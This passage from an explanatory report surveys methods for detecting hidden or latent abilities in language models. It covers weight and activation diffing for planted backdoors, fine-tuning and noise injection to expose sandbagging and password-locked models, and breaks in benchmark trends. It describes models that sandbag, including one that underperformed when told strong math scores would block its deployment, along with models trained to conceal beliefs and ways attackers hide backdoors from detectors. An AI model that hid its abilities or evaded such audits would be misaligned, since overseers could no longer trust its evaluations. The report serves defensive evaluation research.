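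They also tried a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, then trained it further to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to compare against, but an auditor without it would have had to guess what "chocolate", "math" and "Tech" meant. The results also depended on the choice of text. Words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

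### Reading the difference in weights

Both of these methods depend on the text that the researchers run through the models. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead. They subtract each weight matrix of the base model from the matching one in the fine-tuned model and split the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern v in its input and adds one direction u to the model's activations, with strength σ. The parts are ordered by strength, so the first few u's (the leading singular vectors) are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output most.

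Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. They record the highest and lowest alignment between the model's activations and each direction as it processes ordinary chats, and flag any input whose alignment falls outside the range so far. If all inputs come from the same source, the nth has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this guarantees a rate below 1% after about 256,000 inputs. In their tests, the rate fell below 1% on most models.

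| Planted change | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added by LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning (five trigger types) | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoors added by fine-tuning all the weights (three trigger types) | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors added by reinforcement learning (average of five models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Removal of knowledge or harmful content (three models) | 36% to 95% | 0.7% to 1.8% |

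The 67% came from a backdoor whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary chats contained these words often enough to widen the normal range. The detector did better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test with rarer trigger words.

The models with knowledge removed are the closest example of a change in ability. The lowest score, 36%, was for a model trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking. Zhong and Raghunathan restored 77% of its original score on the biology questions by adjusting its activations along the directions they had found, which means much of the ability was still there.

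The table counts inputs, and every model in it had a planted change, so it does not show how often the method would raise suspicion about a model without one. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) came closer to testing this. It used the same kind of weight analysis to distinguish models fine-tuned on harmful answers from harmless models, and obtained AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. The lowest was for pairs trained on identical prompts, where one model had learned to comply and the other to refuse. The study analysed different matrices from the original method and classified whole models instead of inputs, so it was not an exact repeat.

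### What happens when the test includes clean models

A fine-tuned model differs from its base whether or not it has a backdoor, so a fair test needs fine-tuned models without one. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They also trained a version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts.

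They converted the output of every method into ranked lists of words and checked how high the backdoor's own words came. In one backdoor, the trigger made the model bring up whales. The best rank of any whale-related word, out of 72,558, was:

| What the method compares | Plain backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, allowing for the effect of later layers | 1 | 1 |
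| Activations | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 |

The activation and output methods found almost nothing in the second version, since the best of four or five words chosen at random would rank around 12,000 to 15,000 on average. An attacker can hide the backdoor from the weight methods by shuffling the order of the network's internal units, which makes the difference in weights large everywhere without changing what the network does. No method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both tricks.

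Abilities that emerge from ordinary training aren't deliberately hidden, but one that matters for only a few inputs may leave as little trace in the activations on ordinary text as the suppressed backdoors did. In that case, the weights would be the better place to look.

None of the methods ranked whale words highly for the control. The controls did reveal a false alarm in another case, where a backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high for the backdoored model, but in the LoRA version they ranked just as high for the control, which had no backdoor and had only been trained further to refuse. The method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. The researchers also had to choose the target words before scoring, so a good rank shows that the right word was near the top of a list, not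 that an auditor would have picked it out.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model and ranked every token by how strongly the change in weights acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, which means that most of what the measure picked up came from the base model rather than from what the fine-tuning had taught. To correct for this, Khilar compared each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes. The method recovered nothing without this correction, but with it the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

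Even the corrected measure flagged 2 of 6 clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the comparison set. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the measure flagged none of the 6, though with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 39%. The measure also doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the measure had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

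### From a fine-tune to a new generation

These methods work best when two models are the same except for one small, consistent change. But a new generation of model usually starts from new random weights, and often has a different size and design. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is impossible if the matrices have different shapes, and of little use even if the shapes match, because two separately trained networks don't store the same information in the same places, much like the shuffled networks that Petrowitsch and colleagues built.

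Khilar's correction would also be hard to apply. Five clean fine-tunes of the same base model are enough to show what normal change looks like, but a developer is unlikely to have even a few comparable new model generations known to have gained no new ability. Model size may be another obstacle. Khilar cites work in which a weight-based backdoor detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

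Zhong and Raghunathan compared three released chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their base models. They ran a million chat transcripts through each model, collected the ones that aligned most strongly with each direction in the weight difference, and had another language model summarise what those transcripts had in common. Qwen had far more directions involving emoji than the others. In a test on 50 suitable prompts, it used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. They believe nobody had documented this before. Other directions were associated with step-by-step mathematics, which Qwen and Llama used more than OLMo when tested.

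They were surprised to find that all three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. This was the closest the search came to finding an unplanted ability. They confirmed that OLMo's fine-tuning data contained such material, but did not report testing whether the chat models were better at the task than their base models. The same transcripts went through all three models, so the transcripts' content may partly explain the shared result. The method also missed much of the mathematics, which appeared in 5% to 8% of the OLMo training examples they sampled but only 1.5% of OLMo's directions, and political material produced no directions.

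A crosscoder can still compare models with different designs, because it needs only each model's activations on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use one this way, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They reserved some features for each model alone to counter the bias towards shared features. On artificial data with known answers, this found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further.

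Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature made the model's answers more partisan, while an equivalent change had almost no effect on the other model. The search was not very repeatable, since the Llama feature appeared in only two of three runs with different random seeds. Most features that looked exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen. They also caution that finding a feature only in Qwen does not mean Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it differently.

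*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The crosscoder had trouble even separating features shared by both models from those exclusive to one. Many features that it classed as shared pointed in unrelated directions in the two models, and some pointed in opposite directions.

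It is also unclear how much looking inside the models adds. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on internal features with one in which a language model describes how two models' outputs differ. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more general.

These comparisons of released models mostly found habits, opinions and refusals. None found a previously unknown ability that one model had and the other lacked. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features from earlier research, but not a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether it refused requests for copyrighted text. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped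 refusing but usually invented the requested text, so they learned what the model would refuse to do but little about what it had memorised.

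## Fine-tuning and transfer as tests for latent ability

Besides comparing a model's current weights, activations or outputs, a tester can train it briefly on a task and see how fast it improves. If it goes from failing to succeeding after one or two examples, it can hardly have learned the whole task from them, so most of the ability was probably latent. If it needs thousands of examples, it was probably learning something new. Prompting alone may not distinguish these cases, because in both cases the model fails before training.

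Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why it matters for safety whether an ability is latent or absent. People with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information.

### Measuring the speed of learning

To measure how fast a model learns, a tester shows it one question at a time, records the probability it gives to the right answer, and only then trains it on that answer. The code length of the whole dataset is

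code length = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th question, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probability from the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. This is the number of bits it would take to send the answers to a colleague who already has the questions, the starting model and the training procedure. Statisticians call it the prequential code length, a form of minimum description length. Held-out loss measures how well a finished model compresses raw text, while this measures how well a model compresses a set of answers as it learns from them. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used it on a network learning to read handwritten digits, which compressed the digits' labels to about 2% of their original size.

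Take two models that both guess on a set of four-option questions, giving the right answer a probability of 0.25. With invented figures, eight training examples might go like this:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: probability of right answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Model A: bits | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
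| Model B: probability of right answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | |
| Model B: bits | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.51 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 12.5 |

Models A and B would get the same score on a test before training, but A's code length is a third of B's. A model that learned nothing would have a code length of 16 bits.

Some of the code length has nothing to do with learning, because even the trained model is not certain of every answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what n new examples would cost the trained model:

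excess description length = code length − n × (the trained model's average loss on new examples).

For model A this is 4.1 − 8 × 0.15, or 2.9 bits. If model B also reached a probability of 0.90, but only after 1,000 examples that averaged 0.5 bits more than the final level of 0.15, its figure would be 500 bits, so bringing it to the same standard would have taken about 170 times as much information. If the labels are random, the expected figure is zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples.

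In an experiment similar to planting an ability, Donoway and colleagues first taught models multiplication in a different notation, then measured how much information the models needed to learn the target task. This earlier training reduced the amount needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and finds that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

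A model may improve quickly at first during fine-tuning just because it is learning to write "The answer is" before each answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training settings and the order of the examples, so a tester has to hold both fixed when comparing models.

### Restoring abilities that experimenters had hidden

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how much training it takes to bring out an ability that a model certainly has. They hid abilities by fine-tuning models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding task, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then tried to restore the model's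 full performance without using the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

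The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the level the model reached with the password, however many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used. This is a problem for anyone testing for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the hidden ability too. It failed on mathematics when the model's answers without the password were so poor that it hardly ever produced a correct one to reinforce.

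Natural latent abilities may be harder to unlock than abilities that models were trained to hide. In a small artificial task, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to hide it through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to unlock. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built password-locked models by a new method and compared ways of unlocking them. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and adjusting the models' activations was not effective. Similar adjustments had, however, brought out hidden abilities early in the image models of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*.

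These studies show high sensitivity, but a detector also needs a low false alarm rate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (concealing their true ability during a test), and an auditing team had to work out which ones. A single demonstration of the right task restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, though the auditing team ran out of time to try it on one of them. But a model that was not sandbagging also gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the team wrongly classified it as sandbagging. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

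That gain wrongly pointed to sandbagging, but it may still have reflected latent ability, since the harmless model could evidently do better than its first score suggested. The gains on noughts and crosses are weaker evidence of latent ability. After one demonstration, most of the models won nearly every game, but their opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration had taught them all the moves they needed. A large gain from little training is therefore good evidence of latent ability only if the test questions differ enough from the demonstration.

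### Adding noise instead of examples

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried a method that needs no demonstrations. They added small random numbers to a model's weights. This usually makes a model worse if it is already doing its best. If the model is holding back, however, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it hold back before it damages the ability itself. Their measure is

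improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

For each test, the researchers tried five sets of random noise at about 100 strengths each, then divided the best score by the model's score without noise. Models that were not sandbagging had ratios from 1.00 to 1.14, which can exceed 1 by luck because each uses the best of about 500 attempts. Sandbagging models had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training. After reading a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, Mistral's largest model scored 67% on 30 problems. With the right noise, its score rose to 100%.

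Most of these models were sandbagging because a prompt told them to answer incorrectly, which probably made their scores easier to raise with noise. A score can improve tenfold only if it starts at 10% or lower. On four-option questions, noise that just made such a model answer at random would raise its score to about 25%.

Taylor and colleagues later tried noise injection on models they had trained to sandbag. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. This difference was statistically significant but varied too much between tasks to be a reliable signal. For models they had prompted to sandbag, the ratio was about 2. Noise injection also needs a task with a scoring rule, though it doesn't need correct examples. It is best suited to abilities that something in the model is suppressing. If an ability is latent only because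 nobody has found the right prompt, the noise may have nothing to disrupt.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Developers also want to forecast abilities that today's model lacks but a larger one will have. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to do this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They found that fine-tuning on a task shifts the loss threshold at which models begin to beat chance towards weaker models, and that more data shifts it further. By measuring the threshold with different amounts of data, they could estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

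They modelled a task's accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, B is the score before that point and A is the rate of improvement after it. They let the threshold depend on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

After fitting all the constants to the fine-tuned models' scores, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

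Snell and colleagues tested the forecasts on saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion. The four tasks were MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). When they fitted the formula to all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, every forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, their standard for success.

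They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability took 4.3 times as much computing power to train as the best model needed for a successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. Forecasts from still weaker models missed by more than 0.1 nats. These ratios somewhat overstate how early the method works, because they are based on the earliest successful forecast, and on school mathematics a failed forecast came between two successful ones.

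A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also allow a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA 2 on a set of hard programming problems, of which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They forecast that the ability would appear when the loss was about 0.15 nats lower, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

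Snell and colleagues chose the four test tasks because larger OpenLLaMA models could do them, so the study gives no false alarm rate for tasks that a larger model would still fail. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out a latent ability, or it might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Fine-tuning is useful for forecasting in either case, but the current model already has the ability only in the first.

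### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

The same uncertainty applies to reinforcement learning. If it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, a developer could predict the results by testing the model thoroughly beforehand.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a success rate of p, the chance is

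pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. Given 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost always solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

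Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them, at least one answer used sound reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones, whereas training on the outputs of a stronger model can add some.

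*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another experiment, however, a further 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient scoring. The study describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

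The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions such as f and g individually but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn combinations they had not seen. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reach a target number by arithmetic, and it learned to use the form A/B + C even though every puzzle of that form had been removed from its training. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used one on a puzzle that called for it, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

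*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can also take a model beyond what its base model can do. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that this depends on the task. Reinforcement learning makes success more reliable on tasks the base model can already do, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. This seems the most reasonable reading of the experiments so far, though most used fairly small open models. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage where Anthropic's models learn to write code, which suggests that longer training of larger models may add more.

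The dispute suggests that a safety team can test for latent ability early, and with little compute, by sampling a base model many times on a dangerous problem. If the model solves the problem once in 64 attempts, the team should expect reinforcement learning to make it much more reliable. Repeated failure doesn't rule out the ability, because a model that fails 512 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.6%, and it might have all the component skills without yet being able to combine them.

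### Someone has to choose the task

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that no known prompt brings out, but only if the tester trains and scores the model on a relevant task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists fine-tuning a model to perform the specific dangerous task as one of two common kinds of elicitation. The test would cover much more if training on one task also revealed hidden ability in others.

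Fine-tuning on one task sometimes reveals a hidden ability on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that when they had locked several subjects, demonstrations from one often restored performance in the rest, even if each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject they had never locked helped much less. One of the sandbagging models in the auditing game hid its ability only on computer-security challenges. Training it on a reasoning task raised its score on that task by 7 points but did not improve its security score. A single demonstration of a security challenge would have raised that score by about 35 points. The auditors had trained the model on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement in security, and judged it harmless.

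A developer can search more widely by testing the model on many tasks, but each task needs its own score, because an average would dilute a gain on any one task, just as overall loss does. Measuring how quickly the model learns a task also requires a separate training run for that task, so the developer can't save effort by mixing the tasks into one dataset. As with slices of text, running more tests would also produce more false alarms.

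Every task in the battery also needs either good demonstrations or a reliable way to score answers. Taylor and colleagues point out that people may be unable to demonstrate open-ended work such as research, and in some cases may be unable to judge the results either.

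## Breaks in the trend of combined benchmark scores

Developers run every new model on dozens of benchmarks. Several groups combine the resulting scores into one number per model, plot the numbers against release dates and look for a break in the trend. The method is only partly ability-agnostic, because it still depends on someone having written each benchmark, even though nobody has to guess in advance which scores will move.

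### From many scores to one number

A plain average would mislead, since few models take the same set of tests and some tests are much harder than others. Item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams, deals with this by rating the test-takers and the questions together. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

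Here θ is the model's overall level. Each question has two parameters, a and b, where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.

Take an easy question with b = 0 and a = 1, and a hard one with b = 2 and a = 2. A model gets the easy one right and the hard one wrong. To estimate its level, a statistician asks which θ makes that result most likely:

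| Overall level θ | Chance of getting the easy one right | Chance of getting the hard one wrong | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 44% |

The best estimate is about 1.05. If a newer model gets both questions right, it has no best estimate, because the chance of that result keeps rising with θ, from 44% at θ = 2 to 96% at θ = 4 and higher still at θ = 6. The two questions show that the newer model is better, but not by how much.

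Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so P became a model's score on a benchmark. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit could estimate the missing scores because two models with no benchmark in common can still be linked through other models' scores. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

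Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of that team worked, publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from public and internal benchmarks, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes.

### Broad gains and narrow ones

A combined score can reveal a gain that is too small to see on any one benchmark. Suppose an index has 30 benchmarks, chance moves each score by about 3 points, and a new model is 2 points better on all of them. No single score looks unusual. But if the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of only 0.55 points, so the gain is 3.7 standard errors above zero. The cause could be something nobody wrote a test for, such as the model checking its own work more reliably, if it helps a little on many benchmarks.

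A narrow gain, by contrast, barely changes the index. If the new model is 20 points better on one benchmark and unchanged on the other 29, the average rises by 0.67 points, which is hard to tell from chance. If the gain lies outside all 30 benchmarks, the index doesn't move, and more data can't help. Held-out data, however, includes at least some text on which a rare ability would slightly reduce the loss.

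Some of the information lost in a single combined score can be recovered from the gaps between a model's actual benchmark scores and those the formula predicts from its overall level. Ho and colleagues compared the two and found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An evaluator who sees a jump in the combined score can use these gaps to find which tests account for it, but only among the tests in the index.

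### How soon a simulated acceleration shows up

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an index could reveal faster progress by generating artificial histories in which models improved at a steady rate until that rate rose by a factor of 2, 4 or 8. They turned these histories into noisy benchmark scores and estimated each model's level from the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, letting the fitting procedure choose its date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first was large enough.

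The method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated together. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and detection took 4.1 times as long on average at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

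The detector's weak point is its false alarm rate, which averaged 38% in histories with no acceleration and ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At that rate, most alarms would be false unless real accelerations were common. A detector that fires this often will also tend to fire early, so some of its speed in the simulations may be luck of the kind that De Negri and colleagues measured with random alarms. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging periods to investigate.

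In the real record, the estimated break came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new slope was 1.95 times the old one, just under the study's threshold of 2, so the rule, applied strictly, would not have raised an alarm.

### Epoch's search for a break

Epoch AI got similar results from ECI itself, using data going back to late 2021. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch AI cautioned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

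Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is a more careful test, because it scores each proposed trend on data that came later. It uses four measures:

- ECI
- METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, built with the two-parameter formula from results on individual questions
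- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Others included a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly.

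Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the analysts are confident that progress sped up but can't give a precise rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on that setting. If that explains the result, the speed-up is narrower than the other measures suggest. But the null result is weak evidence either way, because the analysts had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which they note leaves limited statistical power to detect a break.

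The three positive results are also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because they all rely on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Several of the mathematics benchmarks were already among those Ho and colleagues had combined.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model known chiefly for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the technical report on its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

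Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about 1.0 point above the same line, a gap Anthropic considered within the normal error. The 90% intervals that Epoch AI gives for recent Claude models on the public index extend about 1.5 to 3.5 points on either side. If AECI has errors of a similar size, chance could easily explain Opus 4.7's distance from the line, but probably not Mythos Preview's.

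How large an acceleration this implies depends heavily on where one puts the break. Anthropic's first analysis, which had the old trend slightly steeper, tried two dates:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubles the estimate, because the later line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

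### Larger model, faster research or a stretched scale

When Mythos Preview was new, Todd considered several explanations for the break in the trend in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One is that the model is unusually large. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, so it may be about five times as large. A company that makes an unusually big increase in training compute gets some of its future progress early, but it can't keep making increases of that size. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 well, since a model from the older, smaller family should stay near the older trend line.

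Another possibility is that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's own research. In an informal poll, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the help was very unlikely to be worth as much as having everyone work four times as fast. Todd cites a lower estimate of 1.6 times from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs compute. Opus 4.7 is little evidence against this possibility, because nine days was too short for any help from Mythos Preview to show.

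The jump could also come partly from the measuring scale. When a model passes nearly everything, the formula has little information for estimating its ability. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any models have done well on them yet. The first model to succeed on one may therefore look further ahead than it is until other results come in. A test's ceiling can also hide progress. Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, when the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

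Outside analysts who converted the AECI score to the ECI scale found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend. They started from Anthropic's own numbers, so this was not an independent check, but it suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors. Todd adds that Anthropic seems to have anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That error would shift or stretch the whole scale, making comparisons with ECI unreliable without changing the five-month lead over Anthropic's own trend.

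### METR's assessment

You can't tell from a single point above a trend line whether scores jumped once or began rising faster for good. By November 2026 there were more points, and METR had spent eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic, with access to staff and to scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

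Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up at Mythos Preview with no change in pace. He argues that this explanation does not hold once the unreleased models are included.

METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors were more important in late 2025.

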